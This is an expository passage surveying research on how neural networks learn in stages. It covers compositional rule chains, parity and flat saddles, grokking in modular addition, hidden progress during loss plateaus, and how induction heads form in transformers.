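The stated rules represent facts in a prompt, and the hidden rules represent knowledge that a model has to store in its weights. For instance, a prompt might include the facts that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday. To work out when John plays, a model must supply the fact that a quarterback plays football.

If the training data contain only full-length chains and their final answers, a statistical-query learner needs either a number of queries or a precision that grows exponentially with k. By the usual conversion from precision to sample size, a polynomial-time learner needs exponentially many examples. Yet about N × k examples, up to logarithmic factors, contain enough information to identify the hidden rules. The task is hard for much the same reason as parity. Following half of the chain correctly gives no information about the final object, because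 the random rules in the other half could lead to any object.

Easier examples remove the obstacle. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, can represent the task with log₂ k + 1 layers, because each layer can join two chains into one twice as long. Wang and his coauthors prove that gradient descent learns the task from polynomially many examples if training starts with one-step chains and moves on to chains of two, four, eight and so on. Training on all these lengths together also works. The later layers get no useful gradient until the earlier ones have formed, so the layers form in the right order without a schedule.

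The proofs fix some of the weights in advance to suit the solution, so they describe a simplified transformer. In an experiment, a standard transformer failed to learn four-step chains when it trained on those alone, but succeeded when its 100,000 training examples were a mixture of one-, two- and four-step chains.

Learning can be fast even when it goes through useful stages. In the proof for the step-by-step curriculum, each stage consists of one large update to the weights that link the steps and another to the weights that produce the answer. In a corresponding experiment, the loss on 16-step chains reached zero only after the fifth and final stage, one stage after the network had mastered eight-step chains. Anyone who tested only 16-step chains would have missed the earlier successes on shorter chains that made the final success possible.

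Intermediate results can help with parity too. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that staged training with intermediate supervision can teach a transformer long parities. Training on only the final answers could not do this with polynomially many examples and queries. Ordering the examples from easy to hard is not always enough, though. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), a network with no room for intermediate computation failed on the harder parities even with this ordering.

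### Downhill paths that are too flat

In the forum exchange about multipliers, the defender of gradual change argued that a large network would almost always have some direction that reduces the loss. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) describes a type of network in which something close to this is true and learning can still be infeasible.

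In a tree tensor network, each unit combines the outputs of the units below it in a way that is linear in any one of them when the others stay fixed, as multiplication is. Such a tree can represent any logical formula that uses each input bit once, so it can represent every parity. By Kearns's theorem, the network can therefore represent some targets that gradient descent cannot learn in polynomial time.

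Furman and his coauthors prove that bad local minima cannot fully explain why gradient descent struggles on these targets. For any target that the tree can represent, every local minimum is a best solution, provided that no smaller set of weights would give the same outputs. Even without that condition, some path leads from any imperfect setting of the weights to a lower loss without the loss ever rising.

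They suspect that the obstacle is very flat saddle points. For the parity of n bits, they examine a saddle where every weight is ½, which they describe as a "halfway" learned state. Near this point, moving a distance d lowers the loss by at most a constant times d to the power n/2 + 1. With 64 bits, the exponent is 33, so moving a distance of 0.1 lowers the loss by at most a constant times 10⁻³³. The product example is flat in the same way when it has 33 parts, and if each part started at 0.01, the wait would be about 3 × 10⁶⁰ units of time.

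The proof shows that the saddle is flat, but it is still a conjecture that the saddle helps make parity hard to learn. The saddle result is also about the parity of all the bits, whereas Kearns's theorem is about the parity of an unknown subset. If the conjecture is right, the defender could be right that a downhill path exists, and the chip designer could still be right that training will not get from one algorithm to the other.

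### Reusing examples

The leap conjecture assumes that the network uses each example once. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) shows that a network can avoid some of the limits by taking a second gradient step on the same batch.

One of their targets is y = z³ − 3z, where z is an unknown combination of the inputs that follows a bell curve. The average of y × z is zero, so the first step gives no information about which combination z is. After that step, however, the network's response to each example depends partly on that example's own answer. When training reuses the same examples, this dependence combines with the answer, and the gradient then depends on quantities such as y³. The average of y³ × z is 324 rather than zero.

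In simulations with 5,000 inputs and batches of 15,000 examples, the network that reused its batch began to pick out the right combination after two steps, while the network that received fresh batches learned nothing. This result disproved a conjecture by Abbe and his coauthors about how far reuse could reduce the number of examples needed. According to *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025), the learning rate can also change which theoretical limit applies to stochastic gradient descent.

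Reusing data does not make every target easy to learn. If changing the sign of z leaves the answer the same, no power of the answer reveals the direction of z, and two steps are not enough. The product of three normally distributed variables also remains hard to learn. Taking powers does not help with parity on bits, because the answer is always +1 or −1, so its square is always 1 and its cube is the answer itself. Dandi and his coauthors expect the broader statistical-query limits to hold even when training reuses data.

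They also think their analysis is closer to real training than theories that assume fresh, independent examples. Real datasets contain many near-duplicates, so a network may train on almost the same example several times in a single pass. The leap conjecture may therefore overstate how long some targets take to learn in practice.

### What a missing stage costs

Training can proceed without long waits when each stage adds one small thing. If a stage requires the network to find a few things at once, the loss stays on a plateau and then drops. If it requires many, the plateau lasts longer than any feasible training run. Under the leap conjecture with 100 inputs, each variable beyond the second that the network must find at once multiplies the training time by 100. A hundredfold increase in computing power would therefore let the network find only one more variable at once.

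When a useful intermediate stage is missing, a network therefore usually won't learn the procedure in feasible time. The plateau-and-drop pattern occurs only when the gap is narrow enough to cross. This partly supports the case for gradual acquisition, because it makes a leap from nothing to a complex reasoning procedure very unlikely. It doesn't support the claim that the stages must be slow, or that the network must be partly able to do the final task at each one.

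The number of training steps is also a poor guide to the size of a gap. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a result in which a variant of stochastic gradient descent learns the parity of k bits in a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of d, using about d^(k−1) examples per step. Crossing the gap still takes a lot of data, but an engineer who can use enormous batches would do it in a few steps.

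These theorems do not show whether natural data supply the stages for general reasoning. Many of them assume that input bits are independent and equally likely to take either value, and parity is easier to learn without that assumption. If each bit is +1 three quarters of the time, x₁ alone has a covariance of about 0.19 with x₁x₂x₃, so a network can get a useful signal from one bit. Human writing is far from meeting that assumption, and it contains short arguments as well as long ones, much like the mixture of chains that made composition learnable.

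*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2026) gives a more general reason for optimism. Jacot considers functions that larger circuits can approximate more closely, with the required size growing quickly as the permitted error shrinks. He proves that the set of these functions is convex, which roughly means that blends of them also belong to the set. This suggests that training might be able to search for small circuits without running into barriers. The measured error rates of language models would place language well inside this set. However, he has not proved that gradient descent finds these circuits.

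Nobody can calculate the leap of general reasoning, because that would require writing down the procedure and knowing which of its parts are useful on the training data. A language model might have a useful intermediate stage for every part, or it might lack one and never learn the procedure from that data.

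## Experiments on small networks that generalise late

Nobody can list the stages that lead to general reasoning, but researchers can list the stages for a task simple enough that they can work out how the trained network does it. The best-studied task of this kind is modular addition. Networks trained on it often show grokking, in which accuracy on unseen examples jumps long after the network has memorised its training examples. To someone who doesn't look inside the network, the ability seems to appear without any earlier stages.

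Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means adding them and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 epochs, each a single training step on all the training pairs. It soon got every training pair right, while its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low. After around 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on those pairs rose to nearly 100%.

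### The algorithm in the weights

Nanda and colleagues studied the finished network's weights and worked out how it adds. The network represents each number as an amount of rotation, like a pointer turning on a dial.

1. The network turns the inputs a and b into waves. It replaces a with cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b with cos(wb) and sin(wb), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. The first two values give the pointer's position after a turns of size w.
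2. It combines the waves with two trigonometric identities: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). These give the pointer's position after both rotations. Because 113 turns of size w bring the pointer back to where it started, a total of 150 leaves it in the same place as 37. The network therefore never has to work out the remainder separately.
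3. It gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the correct answer and lower for every other.

A single value of k would be fragile, because some wrong answer always scores 0.998, just below the correct answer's 1. The network used five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores about 2.6.

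To test this explanation, Nanda and colleagues deleted some of the waves from the network's output. Without the five key frequencies, the network did no better than chance. When they kept only those five, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest of the output had been slightly hurting performance.

### Excluded loss

Once researchers knew the algorithm, they could look for it in earlier checkpoints. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after the five key frequencies are deleted from the network's output. Deleting them greatly raises the loss of a network that uses the general wave algorithm, but hardly affects one that has memorised its pairs, because memorised answers are spread across all the frequencies. If excluded loss rises while the ordinary training loss stays low, the network is relying more on that algorithm for its correct answers.

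For the first 1,400 epochs, excluded loss fell along with the training loss, so the network was memorising. From then until about epoch 9,400, excluded loss rose as the general algorithm gradually took over, but the ordinary loss stayed flat on both the training pairs and the unseen pairs. The loss on unseen pairs dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the network shed its memorised answers.

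Nanda and colleagues also measured restricted loss, which is the network's loss after removing all but the key frequencies. It began to fall before the loss on unseen pairs did. The partly formed algorithm could therefore already do part of the task, but the memorised answers outweighed it on unseen pairs.

The network did go through intermediate stages, and they took a long time. Even the final drop lasted 4,600 epochs, about a third of the time the network needed to reach its final solution. The change looked sudden mainly because the ordinary loss curves did not show the 8,000 epochs of preparation.

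### Why training continues after memorisation

Once a network gets every training pair right, it is not obvious why training would build a second algorithm. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute it to weight decay, which penalises large weights. Training then reduces the sum

training loss + α × ½ × (sum of the squared weights)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. A network can always lower its training loss a little by becoming more confident, but this usually takes larger weights. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces confident answers with small weights. If the general circuit is more efficient than the memorising one, shifting the work to it lowers the sum.

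They illustrate this with two lookup tables. The general table gives the right answer for every pair, while the memorising table is right for training pairs but gives a confident wrong answer for unseen ones. The network multiplies each table by a strength and adds the results to get its scores. The probabilities below assume 113 possible answers and strengths that always add up to 10.

| Strength of general table | Strength of memorising table | Probability of the right answer, training pair | Probability of the right answer, unseen pair |
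|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.995 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.995 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.995 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.995 | 0.96 |

The tables agree on training pairs but disagree on unseen pairs, where the network's answer switches from wrong to right when the general table becomes the stronger one. A steady transfer from one table to the other therefore produces a flat training loss and a sharp rise in accuracy on unseen pairs.

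In their simulation, Varma and colleagues also had to make the general table slow to learn. They made each strength the product of two numbers, much like the product that produced plateaus earlier, and started the general table's numbers lower. The delay disappeared when both tables were equally quick to learn, and the loss on unseen pairs never fell when the general table was the less efficient one.

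The network in the main experiment behaved as this account predicts. The sum of its squared weights fell while the general circuit formed, then fell sharply as the memorised answers disappeared. Nanda and colleagues found that weaker weight decay delayed grokking, and that their networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation (a pressure towards simpler solutions).

Each training step therefore lowers the loss plus the penalty, so a stage can meet the incremental-usefulness requirement just by reducing the penalty. This is only approximately true here, because the training method, AdamW, rescales the step for each weight and applies the weight decay separately. But training can clearly build a general procedure even when the network already does well on every training example.

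The network imagined in the forum exchange about multipliers also contained two correct algorithms, and it too would have needed something like weight decay to move it from one to the other. The defender of that idea doubted that a network would develop two algorithms at once, but a network trained on modular addition does. Although its two algorithms agree only on the training pairs, no other pairs affect training.

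The size of the training set matters because a memorising circuit has to store every new example, while a general circuit handles new examples without storing anything more. Varma and colleagues reasoned that memorising should be more efficient below some critical size. They predicted that a network which had already grokked would go back to memorising if it continued training on a small enough set, and it did. They also predicted that a network might improve only partway if its training set was close to the critical size, and one such network levelled off at 83% accuracy on unseen examples. They made these predictions before running the experiments, so the results support the theory more strongly than a good fit to existing curves would.

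The delay between memorising and generalising disappears with much more training data. Nanda and colleagues found that the loss then falls on training and unseen pairs together, though it still falls sharply after a wait. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) used 20% of the pairs in its own experiments on addition modulo 97, and reports that the delay disappears there too with larger training sets. Limited data therefore explains the delay, but it doesn't explain why the general solution takes a while to appear.

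### The exchange between Pope and Shah

About a year before these explanations appeared, Pope and Rohin Shah had argued about what grokking showed. Pope explained grokking with his hypothesis that shallow circuits gradually merge into general ones. His example was multiplication modulo p, where a circuit could just multiply the two numbers and be right whenever the product is less than p. A network might collect several circuits that each work for one range of products and later combine them.

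Shah accepted that such mergers happen in most networks but thought that grokking occurs where no partial merger helps. He also suggested that the wait before a network generalises may grow exponentially with the complexity of the task. In that case, researchers would see grokking only on simple tasks because they had not trained networks on harder tasks for long enough.

Shah proposed a test. If the network has already found the general rule and is only slow because the gradients are tiny, a learning rate 100 times higher should make the rest of training about 100 times faster. He thought that Pope's account did not predict this speedup, because that account required many mergers in sequence. Tom Lieberum tried the test on modular addition. Raising the rate 100-fold ruined the network's accuracy, but with a tenfold increase the grokking stage took about 150 steps instead of 1,700. Shah called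 this "relatively strong evidence for my view".

Pope replied that faster convergence at a higher learning rate would not favour either account. In his own runs, he raised the rate after 1,000 steps. With a 50-fold increase, the network converged sooner than usual, but with a tenfold increase it never converged. In both runs, accuracy on the training examples fell as soon as the rate went up, so the higher rate disrupted what the network had learned as well as speeding up training.

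Lieberum then tried other tasks. On a task that combines rearrangements of five objects, no increase in the learning rate helped. On modular division, a rate five times higher worked very well from the start of training, but switching to it once grokking had begun destroyed the network's progress. He suggested that the first result might reflect the task as a whole rather than anything special about the grokking stage. Shah agreed and gave up his prediction, concluding "no, you can't just 10x the learning rate once grokking starts", but he kept his wider view that grokking needs an unusual kind of task.

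Shah and Lieberum both later worked on the studies described above, which support parts of each account. Pope was right that the change is gradual. He also noticed that in one set of curves, the loss on unseen examples began to fall thousands of steps before the floor of the training loss did. He concluded that the network initially generalised for some reason other than reducing its training loss. The penalty on large weights could explain why it did.

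Nanda and colleagues found one general algorithm growing alongside the memorised answers, rather than a series of ever more general circuits, each covering more of the unseen pairs. This is closer to Shah's idea that such tasks have only two solutions. But excluded loss was already rising thousands of epochs before the jump, which fits badly with his earlier summary of grokking, in which a network moves mostly at random until it finds the general function.

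### How much of grokking is explained

The circuit-efficiency account explains why a network would end up with the general solution, but it assumes that gradient descent can find that solution. According to *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), earlier work has not fully explained why training on modular addition produces waves. Training does not have to find waves just because they can solve the problem. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also calls earlier theory incomplete, and claims to give a complete account of how the waves form and why grokking follows.

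Researchers are also revising their description of the algorithm. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) reports a recent claim by McCracken and colleagues that networks trained on modular addition carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder procedure, which recovers a number from its remainders when divided by several other numbers. The claim builds on the wave account but differs on what the combined waves achieve.

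In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) show that a network can generalise before its training loss gets close to zero. They trained 20 networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, the training loss of each network varied by less than 8%, while its accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90%. In a small transformer, accuracy on unseen pairs approached 100% while the training loss went up.

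These experiments show that an ability can grow while the training loss rises under one particular training method. The networks were trained with weight decay, and apart from that decay every update had the same length however small the slope was, so the weights kept moving even where the loss was nearly flat. The rising loss is therefore not a counterexample to the claim that each stage must lower the loss under plain gradient descent.

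Kumar and Sankaranarayanan list several other proposed explanations of grokking, including the time it takes to form useful internal features and a change from barely adjusting existing features to learning new ones. Several of these may be true in different settings. For modular addition, researchers now understand fairly well the finished algorithm and how it develops during training. They agree less on why training finds it, and they have no general theory of when other tasks will behave the same way.

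### Hidden progress on parity

A long plateau does not require memorisation. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on parity, where knowing only some of the relevant bits doesn't help predict the answer. The networks received fresh random examples at every step, so they had no fixed set to memorise. The inputs had 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which 2, 3 or 4 mattered.

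The experiments covered 15 network configurations with a wide range of batch sizes, three kinds of random starting weights and three loss functions. For every combination, there was at least one learning rate at which the network solved the task within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 trials. In almost all the configurations, the error stayed flat for a long time and then fell quickly. In two of the wider networks, whose units raise their input to a power, the error fell steadily from early on. Whether the error plateaus therefore depends on the network as well as the task.

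Training that tried sets of bits at random until it found the right one would also produce a flat curve followed by a drop. Barak and colleagues tested this by looking at how finishing times varied. Under random guessing, about one run in twenty would finish within a twentieth of the average time, but they saw no such early finishes in a million trials. The finishing time also depended mostly on the starting weights and hardly at all on which random examples the network saw. In a blind search, a different sequence of examples should have changed the finishing time.

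Their theory gives a reason for the wait. At typical starting weights, the exact gradient is slightly larger for the relevant bits than for the others. Each step adds a little to the relevant weights, and the difference builds up until it affects the network's answers. For an idealised network that multiplies several sums together, they proved that, with at least three relevant bits, the share of training time that passes before the error falls to 49% approaches 100% as the number of inputs grows. The equations are nearly the same as those for the product of parts.

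They also plotted a hidden progress measure, the largest distance any weight had moved from its starting value. It rose gradually while the loss and accuracy stayed flat, and it behaved differently when the network trained on random labels, where there was nothing to learn.

When Barak and colleagues limited the number of examples and added weight decay, the same task produced grokking. This supports the view that grokking occurs when the general solution takes a long time to form and a limited training set gives the network something easier to learn in the meantime.

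### What a transformer does during a plateau

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied plateaus in small transformers, again with fresh examples at every step. They used no weight decay, so the penalty on large weights cannot explain their results. In their main task, the network reads 16 numbers and must output 16 more. The first output is a copy of the first input, and each later output is the sum of two neighbouring inputs modulo 17.

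The network learned to copy the first number early, while its other outputs were still mostly wrong. Gopalani and Hu found similar partial solutions on several other tasks. In multi-digit addition, for example, the network first learned the leading digit, which is always 0 or 1. These results give some support to the claim that intermediate stages are partly capable. But copying a number is not a weak form of adding two numbers, so the early success is weak evidence of how close the network is to the full solution.

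During the plateau, the network also tended to repeat itself. Within about 50 training steps, about 80% of its outputs were identical to the one that followed. Its internal representations of different output positions also became nearly identical, with an average similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. Neither pattern was present at the start, so training had produced them.

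Attention, which controls how much each output draws on each earlier token, was the slowest part to form. In the finished network, each output draws mainly on the one or two inputs it needs. Gopalani and Hu found that the share of attention going to those inputs rose gradually from near zero to about 0.8. It had already increased noticeably between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely falling.

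The researchers then tested whether attention was causing the delay. When they multiplied the attention on the correct inputs by ten from the start, the network learned faster and its internal representations became less alike. When they multiplied it by 0.5 or 0.2, the network stayed on the plateau much longer. They also copied weights from a trained network into new ones. New networks that received the trained attention weights and input representations learned the rest quickly, without a plateau. Copying the weights of other parts made little difference.

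Changing attention changed the length of the plateau, which is stronger evidence than a curve that rises before the loss falls. The result resembles the product example, in which the wait disappeared if most of the parts had already grown. Gopalani and Hu acknowledge that it is still unclear why attention forms so slowly on these tasks.

They also looked for the same patterns in early checkpoints of real language models from Pythia and OLMo, two families whose developers publish copies saved throughout training. They asked four Pythia models, with between 14 million and 2.8 billion weights, 100 simple science questions. Within a few training steps, the average similarity between a model's representations of different output tokens rose from between 0.4 and 0.65 to above 0.9. Many answers consisted of one token repeated. In an OLMo model with 7 billion weights, the similarity was about 0.93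 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600.

Large models therefore go through a similar repetitive phase very early in training. But this check covered only the repetition and the similar representations. It did not test whether slow changes in attention precede sudden gains in a language model's abilities, either early in training or later, when a general reasoning procedure might be more likely to form.

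### Whether anyone would have had warning

In all of these experiments, something inside the network changed steadily while its performance stayed flat. This rules out blind random search as the explanation for these particular jumps, but it does not show that someone watching the training would have predicted them.

Nanda and colleagues could calculate excluded loss only because they knew the five key frequencies, which they had read from the finished network. An observer at epoch 5,000 would not have known which frequencies to remove. The attention measure that Gopalani and Hu used has the same limitation, because it requires knowing which inputs each output should depend on.

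Even a good progress measure may not predict when a jump will happen. Nanda and colleagues said they had no general way to do this. They also needed a lot of manual work to understand one small network that solves one problem, and their measures apply only to that kind of task.

An observer who doesn't know the solution can still track how far the weights have moved, how large they are or how often the outputs repeat. These measures can show that a network is still changing when its loss is flat, which is useful because people often take a flat curve to mean that learning has stopped. But they don't show what the network will soon be able to do, and in a language model that is learning thousands of things at once, the weights would be moving anyway.

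In a more informative test, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan fitted a new output layer to the network's internal features at various points in training, using only the training pairs and leaving the network itself unchanged. On unseen pairs, the features with the new layer reached 90% accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network did. The features could already support the right answers, but the network's own output layer was not yet using them properly.

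An observer could run this test during training without knowing anything about waves, and would get real warning. But the test requires examples of the task and a way to mark the answers. To test for general reasoning, someone would have to choose the problems in advance, and a network could be close to solving other kinds of problem they hadn't thought to include.

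## Experiments on a circuit whose two parts need each other

Modular addition and parity are a tiny part of what language models learn. Induction heads matter more, because they help a model use earlier text in its input. They form in language models of many sizes, provided the model has more than one layer. They are also a hard case for the requirement that each intermediate step be useful, because an induction head depends on another component and neither seems useful alone.

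### How an induction head works

Suppose a model reads the tokens 5 8 2 6 1 9 8. If part of the sequence is repeating, the next token should be 2, because 2 followed the first 8. A transformer can make this prediction with two attention heads, components that pass information from earlier tokens to later ones.

1. The previous-token head, in an early layer, marks each token with the token before it. The 2 gets the mark "after 8", and the 6 gets the mark "after 2".
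2. The induction head, in a later layer, takes the current token, 8, and finds an earlier token with the mark "after 8". That is the 2, so the head copies it and makes 2 a more likely next token.

The circuit needs two layers because the 2 holds no information about the 8 before it until the previous-token head adds it. The same rule applies to all tokens, so it also works for combinations that never appeared in training. For example, if a novel mentions the Dursleys and the model receives the name as the tokens D, urs and ley, an induction head can complete the name the next time D appears.

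### The window in which induction heads form

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed the training of transformers of many sizes. They measured in-context learning, meaning how much better a model predicts text when it has more of the preceding text. Their score is the difference between the average loss on the 50th token of a passage and on the 500th.

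In models with at least two layers, the difference was below 0.15 early in training. It rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training text, then stayed there. For large models, this window covered perhaps 1% or 2% of the training run. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th.

Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models never developed them, and their in-context learning stayed weak. The change was big enough to make the aggregate loss briefly fall more steeply, but some individual predictions got worse. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, the models got better at finishing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

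To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each token could carry some information about the token before it from the start. This does the previous-token head's job, so an induction head needs only one layer. One-layer models then showed the improvement too, and deeper models showed it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small trained models that had only attention layers also removed almost all of their in-context learning.

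*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that removing a head from a finished model shows that the model needs the head at that stage, not that the head's formation caused the ability to develop. For large models, Olsson and colleagues had mainly correlational evidence, sometimes from only 15 points in training. They also suggested that models might learn to combine layers in general when induction heads form, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible at the same time.

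The timing of the window varies between training runs. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) found that three models with about one billion weights each had at least three strong induction heads by about 6, 20 and 23 billion training tokens, respectively.

### Why this is a hard case

A previous-token head that formed first would add information that no other component uses, and an induction head that formed first would lack the information it needs. If every component has to be useful when it forms, training should never produce the pair.

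A previous-token head could form before an induction head because it helps predict short phrases in ordinary text. For example, the word "of" alone is little help in predicting the next word, but "States of" makes "America" likely. An induction head could later use the previous-token head.

Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, tested a task where this route is unavailable. He trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of random tokens in which one stretch appears twice, and the network had to predict the repeated tokens. The tokens are otherwise independent of their neighbours, so information about the previous token helps predict the next one only if something like an induction head can use it to find the earlier copy. The network still learned the task, and its loss plateaued before dropping quickly.

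This is strong evidence against the requirement if a "stage" means a finished component, but not if it means one small change to the weights.

Nanda did not check that the network had formed the standard two-head circuit. He argued that it must combine heads in some way, because a single head cannot pick out a token by looking at its neighbour. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, also trained networks on sequences of independent tokens with added repetition. By their main measure, no induction heads formed, even with very frequent repeats, though other measures detected partial induction-like behaviour. Their result does not contradict Nanda's, because their task repeated pairs of tokens instead of one stretch, but it suggests that the circuit in his network may differ from the standard one.

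### Three explanations

Nanda considered three ways in which training could find such a circuit.

One possible explanation is that the random initial weights already contain faint versions of the parts, which training amplifies, as in the product of parts. People often link this idea to the "lottery ticket" hypothesis, which holds that a randomly initialised network contains small subnetworks that can learn the task well when trained on their own.

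Another possibility is that the weights change at random until a half-formed previous-token head and a half-formed induction head happen to work together. Gradient descent can then improve the pair.

The last explanation is that one part first forms because it is useful for something else, as with organs whose parts first served another purpose. This may well happen when a model trains on ordinary text, but it cannot explain how a previous-token head would form in the random-token task, where the head has no other use.

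Nanda thought the faint versions were most of the explanation. An induction circuit occupies a very small region of the possible weight settings, so random wandering seemed unlikely to find it. A faint version is much easier to reach by chance. Even a head that spreads its attention evenly over all earlier tokens passes on a little information about the previous one, which an early induction head could use. He expected wandering to contribute too, for example if a head with even attention drifted towards giving the previous token slightly more weight.

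Nanda's evidence for this came from modular addition, where the trained network arranges its representations of the numbers in circles. Another researcher, Eric Michaud, took the directions that showed a circle at the end of training and found that the numbers already formed a rough circle along them in the untrained network. This is only suggestive, because it concerns a different task and Michaud chose the directions after seeing the trained network. Nanda also acknowledged that it is hard to distinguish a component that was present from the start from one that arose by chance in the first 200 steps of training.

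Nanda also suggested that the loss falls quickly after the plateau because the two heads speed up each other's improvement. As in the product of parts, each head becomes more useful as the other improves. He called this speculation because he had not measured the slopes on the two heads.

### Fixing parts of the computation

If feedback between parts causes the plateau, supplying some of the parts ready-made should shorten or remove it. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) tested this in small two-layer transformers.

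The task used images of handwritten characters. Each example showed two labelled characters and then a third that matched one of them, and the network had to give the third character's label. The labels changed from example to example, so the network could not memorise which label went with which character. It first learned to choose between the two labels shown, which made it right half the time, compared with a fifth of the time for guessing among all five possible labels. Its accuracy stayed there for a while, then rose quickly to nearly 100% as induction heads formed.

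The researchers then "clamped" parts of the computation, which means that they fixed the output of those parts at the correct values from the first training step onwards while the rest of the network learned normally. They did this in a network with a single head in its second layer, and divided the circuit into three subcircuits:

- The first-layer subcircuit attends to the previous token and copies it forward.
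- The matching subcircuit compares the current character with those copies to find the right label.
- The copying subcircuit passes that label to the output.

| What the researchers fixed | What the network had to learn | What the loss did |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All three subcircuits | Plateau, then a phase change lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Only the attention to the previous token | Everything else | A similar phase change |
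| First-layer subcircuit | Matching and copying | A sharper phase change, lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | First-layer subcircuit and matching | A short plateau, then a phase change lasting about 50,000 steps |
| First-layer subcircuit and matching | Copying | A smooth fall with no phase change |
| First-layer subcircuit and copying | Matching | A nearly smooth fall |

The plateau disappeared, or nearly disappeared, only when the network had just one subcircuit left to learn. Whenever two had to form together, there was still a phase change. Singh and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simple model whose output is a product of three adjustable lists of numbers.

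These experiments give much stronger evidence for the feedback account than Nanda had, because the researchers changed the parts and observed the effect on the loss. They also corrected the usual picture of two interacting heads by showing that copying, which researchers had mostly assumed was easy, was a third part that delayed the others.

When the researchers added more kinds of character, the matching subcircuit took longer to learn but the copying subcircuit did not, while adding more possible labels made copying much slower to learn without slowing matching. Both changes delayed the phase change in the full network, so similar delays in the loss curve had different causes inside the network.

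Another experiment supports the idea of a faint start. The full network had eight heads in its second layer, and all of them developed some induction-like behaviour. Singh and colleagues retrained the network from the same initial weights once for each of these heads, with the other seven turned off. Every head could learn the task alone, but the phase change came at different times. The head that learned fastest alone was also the first to emerge and the strongest when all eight trained together. Some heads evidently started in a better position than others. The network learned sooner with all eight heads than with only one.

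### Where the first slope comes from

Clamping shows what happens once one part is present, but not how training starts when neither is. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) worked this out for a simplified two-layer transformer in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. The transformer reads a list of labeled items, then sees one of the items again and has to give its label.

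The network's weights all start at zero. A product of two parts that both start at zero never improves, but this network does, because attention with zero weights still returns an average of everything the head can attend to. The parts of the circuit then form in a fixed order.

1. Copying forms first. The average over the context includes the right answer, so passing it to the output is slightly better than outputting nothing.
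2. Matching comes next. The first layer is also averaging, so each token carries a faint trace of the tokens before it. In the sequence 5 8 2 6 1 9 8, the first 8 makes up a third of the average at the 2, a quarter at the 6, a fifth at the 1 and a sixth at the 9. Among the tokens between the two 8s, a search for traces of 8 therefore slightly favours the 2, which is the right answer.
3. Attention to the previous token forms last. By then the other two parts make it very useful, so it has a strong slope and forms quickly.

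This is close to the explanation Nanda preferred, except that the faint version of the previous-token head does not depend on lucky starting weights, because any head that averages over earlier tokens provides it.

The analysis also gives a small role to the explanation that parts of a circuit first develop for other uses. At first, copying supports a cruder strategy of guessing something that has already appeared. The network that Singh and colleagues trained used this strategy when it chose between the two labels in view. The strategy should also help in the random-token task if there are many more possible tokens than the sequence contains, because a repeated token has always appeared before. Copying can therefore have a separate use in that task, even though the previous-token head cannot.

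Muşat and colleagues proved that the time until copying forms grows in proportion to the number of item-label pairs in the context, and the time until the whole circuit forms grows with the square of that number. Doubling the length of a long list therefore makes the whole circuit take about four times as long to form. In the proof, only three quantities can change, one for each part. In experiments, training only those three gave almost the same curves as training the whole network, so no other component helped the circuit form.

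*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, extends the approach to a family of tasks. Some require several lookups in a row, with each result determining the next lookup. When more than one circuit could solve the task, the random starting weights determined which one formed, and a small difference in those weights could change the outcome. The paper proves that a network that starts within a certain small set of weight settings stays there. Experiments suggest, but the theory does not prove, that networks starting elsewhere move towards that set.

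### Predicting when the circuit will form

Aoyama and colleagues looked for a rule that would give the timing before training begins. They trained language models with between 50 million and 350 million weights, and also examined existing models with up to 7 billion. The number of training tokens after which induction heads begin to form was approximately

574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

where B is the number of passages in each training step and C is the length of each passage in tokens. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 steps. With 512 such passages, it gives about 410 million tokens but fewer than 800 steps. The size of the model made no significant difference.

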